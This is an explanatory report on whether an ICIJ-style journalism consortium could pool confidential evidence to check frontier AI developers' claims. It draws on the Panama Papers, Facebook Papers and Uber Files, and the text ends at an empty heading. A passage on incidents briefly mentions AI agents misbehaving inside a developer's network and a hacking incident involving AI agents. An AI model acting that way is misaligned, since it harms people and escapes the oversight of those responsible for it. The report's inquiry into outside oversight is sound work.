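# Could a consortium like the ICIJ pool confidential evidence about frontier AI developers?

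## What is the ICIJ, and what would copying it for AI developers mean?

The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) is a non-profit news organisation based in Washington, D.C. It persuades newsrooms in many countries, a lot of them competitors, to work on the same investigation, share what they find and publish together. These investigations often start with a large leak. The ICIJ became famous for the Panama Papers, a 2016 investigation of offshore finance.

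Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, make public statements about how they train, test and use their models, and outsiders mostly cannot check these statements. An investigative consortium like the ICIJ, meaning a group of separate newsrooms that share evidence on one investigation and publish under common rules, might be able to. It would work from confidential evidence, which is documents, data, logs or testimony that a company or state has not made public. No such consortium for AI seems to exist yet, and the ICIJ is the nearest thing to a working model.

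### A small office and a large network

Charles Lewis started the ICIJ in 1997 as a project of the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom he had founded in 1989. Its first editor, Maud Beelman, assigned reporters from a dozen countries to subjects like the tobacco industry and the arms trade, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Panama Papers Showcase Power of a Global Movement*.

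The ICIJ left its parent organisation on 24 February 2017, less than a year after the first Panama Papers stories. The parent, the Center for Public Integrity (2017), expected the split to open up new funding options. ICIJ (2017) gave a reason more relevant to this report, which is that some stories are "too big, too complex and too global" for a single news organisation. That July the US tax authorities granted the ICIJ 501(c)(3) status, the usual American legal form for a charity.

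The ICIJ has a small staff and works with a much larger group of member journalists and media partners. The staff numbered fewer than 15 at the time of the split, and the annual report for 2025, ICIJ's *Ordinary Systems, Extraordinary Harm* (2026), lists about 49 people on its team. Its network includes more than 290 member journalists in over 100 countries and territories, most of whom earn their living elsewhere. The media partners are the newspapers and broadcasters that carry the stories. They numbered more than 80 in 2025, from 50 countries, and included The New York Times and Le Monde alongside outlets like Malaysiakini. The ICIJ and its partners do not pay each other. Partners contribute their reporters' time and in return get the material and everyone else's work on it.

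The ICIJ's revenue in 2025 was $8.8 million, about half of it from foundations and a fifth from governments. It spent $6.3 million, including $1.8 million on data and technology.

Three committees govern the ICIJ, according to its governance page. A board of directors, currently six people, is responsible for the organisation's money and legal duties. A journalism advisory committee consists of experienced investigative reporters. The Network Committee, nine journalists drawn from the membership, oversees the network and has the most to do with trust. Under ICIJ's *Network Committee Charter* (2022), journalists join by invitation only. A candidate needs written endorsements from two members, a record of investigative stories and some evidence that they can share. Membership does not guarantee work, since the ICIJ's editors choose the participants for each project.

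The committee can also dismiss members. Grounds include working for a government, doing advocacy or public relations, and breaking project rules, such as the rule against leaking. A three-person panel investigates a complaint and normally has two weeks to recommend anything from no action to dismissal. The member can appeal to the full committee, whose decision still needs the executive director's approval. Dismissal is the heaviest penalty in the charter, which looks light for someone who has leaked a secret investigation. Presumably it works because a reporter who leaks once isn't invited again. The bar on government work would be awkward for an AI version, because people at government testing institutes are among the few outside the companies who would know how to use a training log.

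### Four statements that outsiders cannot check

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) why much safety-relevant information stays private. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information".

The first example is a statement about how much computing power a company used to train a model. The figure matters because computing power is one of the main things that make models more capable. The company has the figure in its own logs and bills. Outside analysts have to estimate it from their guesses about the company's total supply of chips and from the trend across earlier models, and they have no way of finding out whether their estimate is badly off.

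Or a company might describe the safety tests it ran on a model before its own staff began to use it. In January 2025, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, published the essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. It called on companies to disclose how they decide to scale up their models and how they limit the risks of using them internally. It also called for much stronger whistleblower protections, to give the public some assurance that companies follow their published policies. The essay is old for this field, but its point still seems right, because employees are the people who can see whether a company does what its policy promises.

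Counts of serious incidents are harder still. The public tends to hear about an incident when it affects somebody outside the company, as with the hacking incident involving AI agents, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony on it to the US Senate in September 2026. When an AI agent misbehaves entirely within its developer's network, there is no outside victim to report it. So if a company announced four serious incidents in a year, the count would include only those it noticed and considered serious. Investigating even a known incident takes a lot of access. A July 2026 post summarized in METR's *Updates* sets out the questions an external investigation should answer and the access it might require.

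The last case, how far AI is speeding up a company's own research, has the best public record. In July 2026 Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to infer as much as he could from a single number published by Anthropic, which had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. That doesn't mean they did eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. But if the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, every standard economic model that Kwa tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree. The result depends heavily on the assumption about quality, which outsiders can't test because they can't read the code.

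A month later, in a public risk report, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its work considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". (Kwa may have been estimating a slightly different quantity, so the two figures need not conflict.) The company also had a private version of the report, which METR read. Brinsa (2026), *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, says that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". By Brinsa's account, the public sentence gave readers a firmer impression than the company itself had, though it wasn't false. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that an earlier risk report, from February 2026, also relied substantially on private material, in that case internal test suites and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

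Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verification and auditing is premature because companies don't make "structured, standardized claims about risk and safety" that anyone could confirm or refute. This seems largely right, though it is more of a problem for some questions than others. A figure for computing power can be checked for accuracy, and dated records could settle whether a test came before internal use. But somebody would have to define "serious" before anyone could check claims about serious incidents, and even people who have seen the private data on research speed-up are unsure how to interpret it. A consortium that obtained all the evidence might still be unable to answer some of these questions.

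### Two ways for the evidence to get out

A leak channel is a route by which insiders pass on confidential evidence without their employer's agreement. The Panama Papers began with one, when an anonymous source wrote to a German newspaper, "this is John Doe. Interested in data?", according to GIJN. The source was the only insider who consented. Once the files were leaked, the firm they came from could not stop publication by withholding permission, because that decision now lay with editors and possibly with courts. The source used a false name because they faced most of the danger.

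An access channel is an arrangement in which a company agrees to show confidential evidence to an outside evaluator on terms the company sets. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started to give a team from METR "employee-like access". For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to tell readers that this had happened. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that, under older terms, Anthropic could have vetoed their whole review, although it removed nothing.

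In an access channel, the company risks its secrets and possibly its reputation, but no employee has to risk a career. The evaluator risks not being invited back. Readers also take some risk, since they may have to accept a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it.

An AI consortium could in principle draw on both channels, but it may not be able to do so for long. A company that opens its systems to an outside body will want to know whether that body is also taking documents from its staff.

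### What the proposal claims

Pooling means bringing evidence from several sources, companies or countries together in order to compare it. With that term in hand, "an ICIJ for AI" comes apart into three separate claims, which the sections that follow test:

1. Pooling reveals things that single sources cannot.
2. A neutral body can hold the evidence safely.
3. Joint publication makes the findings believed and hard to suppress.

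One of these could hold while another fails, and the ICIJ's own record supports them to different degrees.

The ICIJ has a good record of pooling evidence and of pooling reporters, which are rather different activities. For The Coin Laundry, a 2025 investigation of cryptocurrency and money laundering, reporters collected hundreds of wallet addresses (roughly, account numbers) from scam victims, sanctions lists, police reports and regulatory complaints, then traced tens of thousands of transactions. One victim's wallet address is evidence of one theft, but by combining the addresses, reporters could see which exchanges the money kept passing through. For the Panama Papers, the documents came from one source, and the ICIJ brought together reporters from dozens of countries to go through them. A consortium for AI could copy the Panama Papers method if it received a large leak from one developer.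 To compare incidents or safety tests across the industry, it would need evidence from several developers. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so one outside body can clearly gain access to several developers, but comparing one company's evidence with another's would require further permission.

Whether the holder of the evidence would be safe is a separate question from whether it would be neutral. The ICIJ shared more than 750,000 secret documents with over 120 journalists in 20 countries for its investigation of the Angolan businesswoman Isabel dos Santos. Evidence about AI may well attract more determined thieves, and it may stay valuable to them for longer, because a rival can use a stolen training method. METR had two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the second,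 attackers systematically probed its publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes that they reached nothing sensitive.

The ICIJ states on its *Our supporters* page that donors have no influence over its stories and no advance knowledge of them. But some donors are governments, and any donor can stop giving. The US State Department did so in April 2025 because the work no longer fitted the department's priorities. The ICIJ still took in more than it spent that year. Money is probably not the main obstacle for an AI version either, since METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, about eight times the ICIJ's revenue for 2025.

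The remaining feature is joint publication. The ICIJ argues that scrutiny by colleagues from different countries and traditions makes its stories more accurate and harder to dismiss as biased. It also points out that "Stories suppressed in one country can appear in another." These claims deserve some discount because the ICIJ is describing its own strengths, but the Panama Papers clearly had an effect. Within a year, governments and companies had opened at least 150 inquiries, audits or investigations, and Iceland's prime minister had resigned.

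It is less clear how much of that was due to publishing together. The ICIJ's director, Gerard Ryle, told GIJN that the Panama Papers reporters also went outside the leaked files, to court records and other public records. A sceptical reader or a tax office could do some of the same checking. It is much less obvious what outside records someone could use to check a leaked training log.

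## How does an ICIJ investigation get from a leak to joint publication?

The Panama Papers are the best-documented example, because the people who worked on them have described nearly every stage. The records came from Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm known for setting up shell companies, which exist mostly on paper and can hide who owns a bank account or a house. There were 11.5 million records, or 2.6 terabytes of data. Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, put the team at more than 370 journalists in over 80 countries. (An article by one of the ICIJ's funders, Open Society Foundations' *The Investigative Journalism Collaboration That Produced the Panama Papers*, has 76 countries.)

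### Giving away a scoop

In early 2015 the source known as John Doe offered the records to Bastian Obermayer, a reporter at the Munich newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. The source insisted on encrypted messages, refused to meet and warned that exposure would put their life in danger, according to ICIJ's tenth-anniversary account, *The story that rocked the world*. The source said in the Center for Public Integrity's *John Doe explains Panama Papers* that other media organisations had already rejected the leak.

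Some of Obermayer's colleagues wanted to keep the story for their own paper. But he had worked on ICIJ projects before, and three of the paper's five investigative reporters were ICIJ members, as Worldcrunch notes. They persuaded their editor to share it.

Le Monde had gone through much the same argument a year earlier, when it had leaked data on more than 100,000 clients of HSBC's Swiss private bank. One of its editors, Serge Michel, thought the paper could handle 3,000 French names but not 120,000 from everywhere else. Even so, he needed three months to persuade his bosses to share, according to Buzenberg's *Anatomy of a Global Investigation* (2015). A newspaper in this position mostly gives away stories it could not have written anyway, so sharing is much easier than it sounds.

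The ICIJ also needed convincing, since its staff were tired and had already covered tax havens. Its director, Gerard Ryle, flew to Munich to look at the files. He and Obermayer already had about a million Mossack Fonseca documents from an earlier source, and they spent hours comparing them with the new files. The two sets matched, which persuaded the journalists that the new files were genuine. The match was strong evidence, because a forger would have had to stay consistent with a million documents that were not public. But the journalists were lucky to have the earlier documents, and a consortium that received the first big leak from an AI company would have no earlier leak to compare it with.

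Ryle then approached The Guardian and the BBC, hoping that big names would attract others. Guardian editors worried that it would be more of the same, but both outlets joined. An American broadcaster turned him down after several meetings. By the last one, about two months before publication, the team had already traced $2 billion to offshore accounts connected to Vladimir Putin, but one producer asked, "Gerard, what else you got?" So the broadcaster knew about the project for months without joining it, and apparently kept quiet.

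### Who gets in

Marina Walker Guevara, then the ICIJ's deputy director, chose most of the reporters. She wanted people with a solid record who would share notes, interviews and documents, sometimes for a story published under someone else's name. Her published list of what the ICIJ looks for in partners also includes being generally nice.

The network charter requires endorsements and evidence of teamwork, which seems to be a formal version of this. The ICIJ committee considers a candidate's own record first and their employer second. Members who move into government or public relations cannot stay, even as alumni.

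Most of the people who worked on the Panama Papers were not members, though. The core group in September 2015 was about 100 journalists, all members, and it grew to nearly 400 by publication. *When the Weakest Link is Strong* (McGregor, Watkins and colleagues, 2017), a study of the project's security, explains how the ICIJ managed this growth. The ICIJ first approached a member, who talked to a very small group of colleagues in the same newsroom. If the newsroom took on the story, the ICIJ trained those colleagues and gave them access, and the member was responsible for making them follow the rules. Each newcomer therefore answered to a colleague in their own newsroom, which is probably a stronger check than a signed form sent to the ICIJ.

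### Making the files searchable

One person working nonstop at one minute per record would need about 22 years to read the Panama Papers. Many of the files were scans, images and emails that a normal search engine couldn't read.

*Infrastructuring Collaborations Around the Panama and Paradise Papers*, by Díaz-Struck, Schilis-Gallego and Romera, describes how the ICIJ's engineers combined several programs to deal with this. Tesseract turned images of pages into text, and Apache Tika extracted the text and basic details from other kinds of files. Apache Solr then built an index so that a search for a name could return every document containing it. The ICIJ's own software, Extract, divided the work among up to 30 servers.

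Reporters used the results through three websites:

- Blacklight was the search page. Reporters could look up one name or run a whole list at once, such as all the members of a parliament.
- Linkurious drew diagrams of the links between people and companies. A reporter who typed in the name of Iceland's prime minister, Sigmundur Gunnlaugsson, would see that he had been a shareholder in a company called Wintris, and could then return to Blacklight for the documents about Wintris.
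- The Global I-Hub was a private forum, which its users compared to Facebook. Reporters formed groups around a country or a subject and posted what they found.

Ryle told Raab in *Behind the Panama Papers* that using the forum was compulsory. The ICIJ calls this "radical sharing", and it seems to have mattered a lot. A few days before publication, a reporter in Pakistan posted the name of an Indian actress he had noticed in the files. Ritu Sarin of The Indian Express remembered the message after going to bed and got up to look, which gave her another front-page story.

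In earlier projects the ICIJ had given reporters copies of the data on hard drives. This time it kept the files on its own platform, where it could see how much each person downloaded and revoke anyone's access. The arrangement helped after publication, when Finland's tax authority threatened to raid the homes and newsroom of journalists at the public broadcaster Yle unless they handed over the documents. According to ICIJ's *Global headlines and a public reckoning*, the journalists didn't have them.

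Each site required a password and a temporary code from the user's phone. The ICIJ also made everybody set up PGP, a form of email encryption that is notoriously awkward to use. Almost half of the 118 journalists who answered an ICIJ survey had never used PGP before, yet 63% found the security rules more easy than hard. The survey results may be a bit flattering, because only a third of the outside journalists answered and the ICIJ was asking about its own work. Still, the rules can't have put them off much, since 64% said they had used Blacklight at least daily in the last three months.

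McGregor and colleagues consider the project a rare success in computer security. Nobody has identified a breach, but the researchers found that the ICIJ had no systematic way of detecting one. The ICIJ's most serious known mistake came after publication, when a partner showed the address of one of the sites on television and the ICIJ had to disconnect all users and move the site.

The more important limitation is that the system's designers deliberately left governments off their list of likely attackers, since governments stood to recover tax. They worried instead about criminals, companies and the politicians named in the files, which was one reason they felt able to rent storage from Amazon. Anyone holding a frontier developer's training methods would have to plan for attacks by states, so we can learn rather little from the Panama Papers about whether a consortium could keep that kind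 of evidence safe.

### From a name in the files to a story

Anuška Delić, a Slovenian reporter, got about 4,000 results when she searched for Slovenia. One led to Dejan Zavec, a popular boxer with a company in Anguilla. Offshore companies are usually legal, so she had to work out what Zavec's was for and whether the public had any reason to know. "Just because people would be interested doesn't make it public interest," she says in ICIJ's *Cracking the veil of secrecy*. The Anguilla company had taken over another of Zavec's firms, which held the property for his gym. Zavec denied owning the Anguilla company, then acknowledged that he had founded it and had not told the tax authorities.

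In Iceland, the ICIJ found the name of the prime minister, Gunnlaugsson, early on but needed someone who knew the country. Swedish partners suggested Johannes Kristjansson, who left his job at the national broadcaster and covered his windows with black plastic. He went through parliamentary records, company records and thousands of bankruptcy records. The leak showed that Gunnlaugsson had co-owned a company called Wintris, but Kristjansson needed the public records to show that he had not declared it when he entered parliament in 2009. Gunnlaugsson sold his half to his wife later that year for one dollar.

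Before publication, reporters put their findings to the people named in them. The ICIJ normally allows several weeks for this right of reply. This is partly for fairness, but it also helps reporters check facts, as the HSBC investigation had shown a year earlier. The bank's lawyer first told the ICIJ to destroy the "stolen property". After reporters in dozens of countries sent questions, the bank wrote again and acknowledged that standards at its Swiss private bank had been "significantly lower than they are today".

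A right of reply has the drawback of warning the subject. Putin got only a week to reply, because the Russian partners wanted time to leave the country before he saw the letter. The Kremlin responded by calling a press conference and accusing the ICIJ of preparing an "information attack", the first public mention of the project. The partners still waited for the agreed date, and the first stories appeared at 2 p.m. on 3 April 2016.

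The ICIJ did not edit all of these stories, because it had given up after years of trying to edit and fact-check everything its members wrote. It checks the shared data and its own stories, and each newsroom takes editorial and legal responsibility for what it publishes. Some news organisations dislike this because it links their names to work they do not control.

### Why rivals keep the embargo

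Buzenberg calls a joint deadline "sacrosanct" but describes how much trouble it causes. German papers like to publish big investigations on a Saturday and American ones on a Sunday, and some partners are impatient while others aren't ready. *How they did it* (2016), an account from inside the Panama Papers project, says that the worst moments came when news broke about people the reporters had already found in the files. The ICIJ then had to persuade its partners to hold back, and nobody broke the embargo.

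An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a newspaper values each ICIJ project at 10 more than the stories its reporters would otherwise have written, in whatever mixture of readers, prizes and reputation its editor cares about. Publishing the current story a day early would bring an extra 15, once, but the ICIJ would never invite the newspaper again. If the editor expects five more projects, publishing early would gain the newspaper 15 and lose it 50, so it is better off waiting. If the editor expects only one more, publishing early would gain it 15 and lose it 10, so it is better off publishing early.

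More generally, let *p* be the chance, after each project, that there will be another one worth joining. The expected number of later projects is then *p* + *p*² + *p*³ and so on, which comes to *p*/(1 − *p*). The newspaper keeps the embargo if

10 × *p*/(1 − *p*) > 15,

that is, if *p* is more than 0.6.

Repeated projects are therefore essential, because a consortium formed for a single leak would have no later projects to exclude anyone from. By 2016 the ICIJ had published four investigations based on big leaks in three years, often with the same reporters. Ryle recalled in an ICIJ interview that he liked to say "leaks beget leaks".

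The decision to wait also depends on how much the scoop is worth, which is more when the partners compete for the same readers. A Finnish broadcaster that publishes a day before The Indian Express takes few readers from it. If the scoop were worth only 3, the newspaper would wait whenever *p* was above about 0.23. For two papers in one city, the scoop might be worth 30, and *p* would have to exceed 0.75 for either to wait. Each would also have more reason to publish first because the other might.

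This fits the ICIJ's experience fairly well. Most European news organisations publish in their own language and don't compete head to head, and collaboration worked much better there than in the United States. The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal often declined to take part in the early projects because they wanted exclusives. (The Times has since become a partner, so this may have been partly habit.)

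The last condition is that the evidence was about somebody else. Süddeutsche Zeitung lost no secrets of its own by sharing Mossack Fonseca's. Suppose each project required a newspaper to reveal something about itself, and that this reduced its payoff by 12. Staying in would then be worth −2 per project, so the newspaper would prefer to be excluded, and no value of *p* would make it wait. AI companies asked to pool evidence about themselves would be much closer to this case.

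The example assumes, reasonably, that the ICIJ would know who had broken the embargo, since a scoop has the newspaper's name on it. A private tip to a friend would be harder to trace. The example also assumes that editors only care about their own gains, but the reporters' behaviour suggests otherwise. Kristjansson went without an income for months. Walker Guevara told every new partner not to discuss the work even with a husband or wife, and she believed that one indiscretion could have ended the project. Most of the reporters probably kept quiet because they didn't want to be the person who ruined it.

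Outlets also gained from waiting. Mike Hudson, an ICIJ editor, told Poynter that publishing together creates "a critical mass" of attention, so that each outlet doesn't end up with a smaller audience. Joint publication also gives some protection against court orders. HSBC began to seek an injunction against The Guardian, then dropped it. Buzenberg thinks this was because so many other outlets were about to publish the same material. He isn't neutral, as a former head of the ICIJ's parent organisation, but an injunction in one country would probably have achieved little.

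Joint publication gives less protection against a government that finds out early. In November 2013, officials warned the ICIJ's partners in mainland China to stop working on an investigation of the Chinese elite's offshore companies, and they withdrew at once. The other partners published two months later. China blocked dozens of foreign news sites, but this took several days, and copies had already spread by email.

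### Should the ICIJ publish everything?

Three days after the first stories appeared, WikiLeaks, which had published huge collections of secret American documents, accused the ICIJ of "1 percent journalism" for holding back more than 99% of the files. The share released was actually well below 1%, since the ICIJ and its partners had released only 151 documents by then, according to IBTimes UK's *Panama Papers*. The WikiLeaks spokesman, Kristinn Hrafnsson, did not object to a delay, but he told a Russian broadcaster that everyone should eventually be able to search the whole collection (Sanders, 2016, *WikiLeaks slams 'Panama Papers' strategy*). The Daily Dot also argued that even 400 journalists working for a year could not get through 11.5 million documents.

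Belgian tax inspectors working on 202 Panama Papers cases complained that not having the original files made the job harder, according to The Brussels Times' *Tax authorities have recovered over a billion euros since Panama Papers leak*.

The ICIJ and Süddeutsche Zeitung gave several reasons for refusing. One was privacy, because the files contained passports, bank records and private emails, many belonging to people who had done nothing wrong. Another was independence from the police. Ryle said the law protected the ICIJ from "becoming an arm of law enforcement", and Yle's reporters argued that if one newsroom handed over files, future sources might stay silent. Süddeutsche Zeitung's reporters also said they couldn't rule out someone identifying the source from the data. WikiLeaks called this last reason "entirely bogus", according to MintPress News.

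The concern that publishing the files could expose the source seems credible. Someone at Mossack Fonseca who knew which employees could open which folders might learn a lot from seeing what had leaked and what hadn't. The newspaper could also never take the files back if it had misjudged the risk. The source, John Doe, remains anonymous ten years later and still fears for their life. That makes the caution look sensible, though it doesn't prove that publication would have exposed them.

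Privacy is a good reason to withhold some of the leaked material but not all of it, and the ICIJ seems to agree. It publishes a searchable database of the names of companies and the people connected with them, leaving out the emails, passports and bank records. Díaz-Struck and colleagues report that the database covers more than 785,000 offshore entities from several leaks, and that journalists have used it to start new investigations. The ICIJ has also continued to give more reporters access to the files themselves, over 500 in total.

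The database is a reasonable compromise for somebody who wants to look up a company. It is less useful for checking whether the journalists left out an email that changes the meaning of a story. For that, readers have to trust the newsrooms that saw the files. It probably helps that there were more than 100 of them, with some reason to notice one another's mistakes.

### Money recovered, people convicted and what the leak left out

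Governments have recovered at least $1.3 billion in taxes and fines because of the Panama Papers, according to the ICIJ's *Ten years after the Panama Papers* (2026). The true total is probably higher, because many governments don't track the amount or won't disclose it, and the ICIJ uses the lower figure when it gets a range. Sweden had recovered more than $237 million by mid-2024, France more than $208 million by the end of 2022, and Spain about $175 million.

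The total has not grown much, however. ICIJ's *Panama Papers revenue recovery reaches $1.36 billion as investigations continue* had already reported about the same amount. Since then, some countries have added large sums, while others have corrected their figures downwards. Officials also collect much less money than they find. By early 2026, India had identified about $1.4 billion in undisclosed offshore investments linked to the Panama Papers. The last figure it gave for tax collected, in ICIJ's 2025 count, was $17.4 million.

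Gunnlaugsson announced within 48 hours that he would step down. Pakistan's Supreme Court removed the prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, in 2017, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison a year later. As recently as July 2026, New York's authorities fined the Swedish bank Swedbank $50 million (Cota, 2026, *Swedbank fined $50 million by New York authorities over Panama Papers revelations*).

The people who ran the law firm have mostly fared better in court. In 2024, Panama's courts acquitted 28 people of money laundering, including the firm's co-founder Jürgen Mossack, in a case about shell companies used in scandals in Brazil and Germany. In April 2026, a German court convicted a former co-owner, Christoph Zollinger, of aiding tax evasion that had cost about $15 million. The acquittals don't necessarily contradict the reporting, because a reporter can show that a politician concealed a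 company without showing that anyone broke the law, whereas a prosecutor has to prove that a particular person committed a particular offence. Joint publication is effective at prompting resignations and inquiries, but courts may reach a different conclusion years later.

The record on new laws is mixed. New Zealand tightened its rules on trusts controlled from abroad, and their number fell from nearly 12,000 to just under 3,000. The European Union has taken Panama off its list of tax havens after the country introduced new rules and checks (Cota, 2026, *Panama removed from EU's tax haven 'blacklist'*). The United States passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to tell the Treasury who owns them, but its central database has stalled under the Trump administration. Similar reforms promised after the Pandora Papers, a later ICIJ investigation, have also fallen short (Medina, 2026, *Five years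 after the Pandora Papers, transparency laws lose their teeth*).

An earlier ICIJ project, Offshore Leaks, provides some of the better evidence that publication by a consortium adds something even when officials already have the facts. Ryle knew that several governments had received much the same data a year or two before the journalists did, and they appear to have done little with it. About a month after the ICIJ published its stories in 2013, tax authorities in the United States, Britain and Australia announced that they were working on the data together. They may have been planning this already, but the timing suggests that publicity made a difference.

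Publicity doesn't help with files that nobody leaks. The Panama Papers covered the clients of one law firm, and the ICIJ didn't choose the firm. In 2014 the ICIJ had tried to move away from relying on leaks because it didn't want to be known as an outfit that "just" gets them, according to the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University. One of its reporters, Sasha Chavkin, began going to World Bank seminars and heard complaints about people losing their homes to Bank-funded projects. More than 50 journalists from 21 countries eventually worked on the story, going through thousands of the Bank's documents. They estimated that its projects had physically or economically displaced 3.4 million people over a decade.

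So the method can work without a large leak. In the Bank investigation, though, the people harmed knew what had happened to them and could tell a reporter, and the Bank had a panel that heard their complaints. If an AI company skipped a safety test, there would probably be no such witnesses outside the company.

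## What have leaks about technology companies shown so far?

Several consortia have worked on leaks about technology companies. The most useful cases to compare are the Facebook Papers and the Pegasus Project, both from 2021, and the Uber Files, from 2022. Reporters had very different evidence in each case and had to check it in different ways. Leaks about AI companies have been smaller, and single news outlets have mostly handled them.

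### Facebook's research on itself

Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook (now Meta), leaked tens of thousands of pages of internal documents. The Wall Street Journal published the first stories in September 2021. She also used the documents in complaints to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. Her lawyers removed the names of users and lower-level employees, then gave the redacted versions to Congress and a group of newsrooms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Just what are the 'Facebook Papers'?* (2021).

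Facebook had studied how its products affected people, so reporters could quote its findings instead of measuring the harm themselves. Quartz's *States sue Meta* reports that in one internal study, 13.5% of teenage girls said Instagram made thoughts of suicide worse and 17% said it made eating disorders worse. Survey answers like these can't prove that Instagram caused the harm, but Facebook could hardly dismiss them as the work of its critics, and it argued about interpretation instead. Axios' *Facebook exec warns of "more bad headlines"* (2021) reports that Nick Clegg, its head of global affairs, warned staff that the coverage would "contain mischaracterizations of our research". A leaked internal risk assessment from an AI company would probably lead to the same sort of argument.

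The Facebook Papers consortium was rushed. A public relations firm working for Haugen emailed reporters to offer them the documents, which they received on 10 October, 15 days before the joint deadline. The Associated Press coordinated 17 American outlets and kept in touch with a separate European group, according to *AP leads Facebook Papers consortium*. The members agreed not to contact Facebook until a few days before publication, and Facebook never saw the documents.

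The embargo broke down three days early. The Wall Street Journal had its own copies and, according to Axios, had not joined the group. On the Friday it published a story about Facebook's role in the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. The consortium then lifted its embargo on that material, and The New York Times, NBC News and others published at once. The group's shared Slack chat lasted until the day after the official deadline.

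This is roughly what the embargo example in the previous section would predict for American rivals with no later project to look forward to. It isn't a clean test, though, because a newspaper outside the agreement published the first story. In Axios's *Too big to cover alone* (2021), Michael Hudson of the ICIJ said that such a hasty effort couldn't manage "the truly deep and global kind of reporting" that improves these stories, though he saw some value in letting each newsroom make its own judgements.

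Alex Heath, a reporter at The Verge, noticed that Haugen's team had also left out Indian, South American and Middle Eastern outlets, even though her main complaints included Facebook's neglect of developing countries. A writer at The Caravan, an Indian magazine, had contacted her on 8 October and was still trying after publication. Reporters at Gizmodo, a technology site, eventually started sharing documents with foreign newsrooms on their own initiative, according to The Fine Print's *The End of the Facebook Papers Consortium*. The ICIJ would have avoided this gap because it chooses partners partly by which countries appear in the files.

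Some members thought that the public should have the documents too. One member's article in Nieman Lab, *I'm in the consortium possessing the leaked Facebook documents* (2021), argued for dissolving the group. *We're Making the Facebook Papers Public* (2021) announced Gizmodo's plan to publish as many of the documents as possible, with independent monitors to help protect people's privacy. The case for publishing was stronger than it had been for the Panama Papers because Haugen had already gone on television, so the files could not give away her identity, and her lawyers had removed many of the names. Some names remained, and a few days after the deadline the public relations firm paused the releases to check the redactions again.

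The leak had large consequences, though they took a while. Massachusetts opened an investigation soon after Haugen's disclosures, and its attorney general later confirmed that the state's lawsuit would rely substantially on her documents, according to News From The States. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add protections for children to settle claims by 47 states. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) puts Meta's 2025 revenue at $201 billion, so the payment equals about one month's revenue. Haugen, the Journal and the states' own investigators probably deserve most of the credit. The consortium's contribution is hard to judge because the Journal's stories came out before the consortium existed.

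The leak may also have made later evidence worse. Jason Sattizahn, who worked at Meta for more than six years, told the Senate that after Haugen's disclosures, lawyers reviewed and edited nearly every research report he published there. In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), he adds that lawyers sometimes blocked a study because it would be "risky" for Meta to know the results. Meta denies that its lawyers edit results and says it has approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. Sattizahn was one of six whistleblowers who gave sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents, so his account deserves some weight, although he can't show that the leak caused the change. An AI company could respond to a leak similarly, by writing less down or by not running tests that might embarrass it. That would be harmful, since the company needs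 those tests too.

### Uber's calendars and emails

Mark MacGann was Uber's chief lobbyist for Europe, the Middle East and Africa from 2014 to 2016. In early 2022 he gave The Guardian more than 124,000 records, including 83,000 emails. The Guardian shared them with the ICIJ, which brought in more than 180 journalists from 29 countries.

The files contained little research that reporters could simply quote. They were mainly about who had met whom and what they had asked for, and ICIJ's *How we unearthed Uber's controversial playbook from a cache of employee communications* explains how the data team worked this out:

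1. The team extracted planned meetings with politicians and officials from Uber's calendars.
2. It read thousands of emails and messages to confirm that the meetings had taken place.
3. It looked for the same meetings in public records, such as the European Union's transparency register and the diaries that officials have to publish in some countries.

The team found more than 100 meetings that nobody had publicly disclosed, including 12 with representatives of the European Commission. It could identify them as undisclosed only because some governments require officials to declare their meetings. In countries without such a rule, a reporter could show that a meeting happened but not that anyone should have disclosed it.

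Two figures from one company can differ without either being false. The number of markets that Uber gave in its financial statements didn't match the number on its website, and Uber eventually explained that it had changed how it counted cities in 2020. Such differences seem even more likely for a figure like the computing power used to train an AI model, because a company has to decide whether to include failed runs and early experiments.

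Uber acknowledged "mistakes" and "missteps" and said that it had changed completely since 2017. It also attacked the source, Mark MacGann, noting that he had sued the company over a bonus and saying that he had blown the whistle "only after his check cleared", for €550,000. MacGann answered that he had first contacted The Guardian in December 2021, five months before Uber settled, according to ICIJ's *Ex-Uber lobbyist Mark MacGann comes forward as source of the Uber Files*. He also admitted his own part in the misconduct. His motives mattered much less than they would have if the story had rested on his memory, because reporters had the messages. In one, MacGann himself wrote that colleagues had cut access to the computer systems during a raid so that police wouldn't "get much if anything".

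The age of the files was a more serious weakness. They ended in 2017, five years before publication, so Uber could answer that it had changed under a new chief executive. ICIJ's *Frequently asked questions about the Uber Files* says that it was not yet clear whether the stories would lead to new investigations. Five-year-old files from an AI company would describe models that hardly anyone still used. They might still show whether executives had lied, but they would be a poor guide to current risks.

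### A list of phone numbers with no explanation

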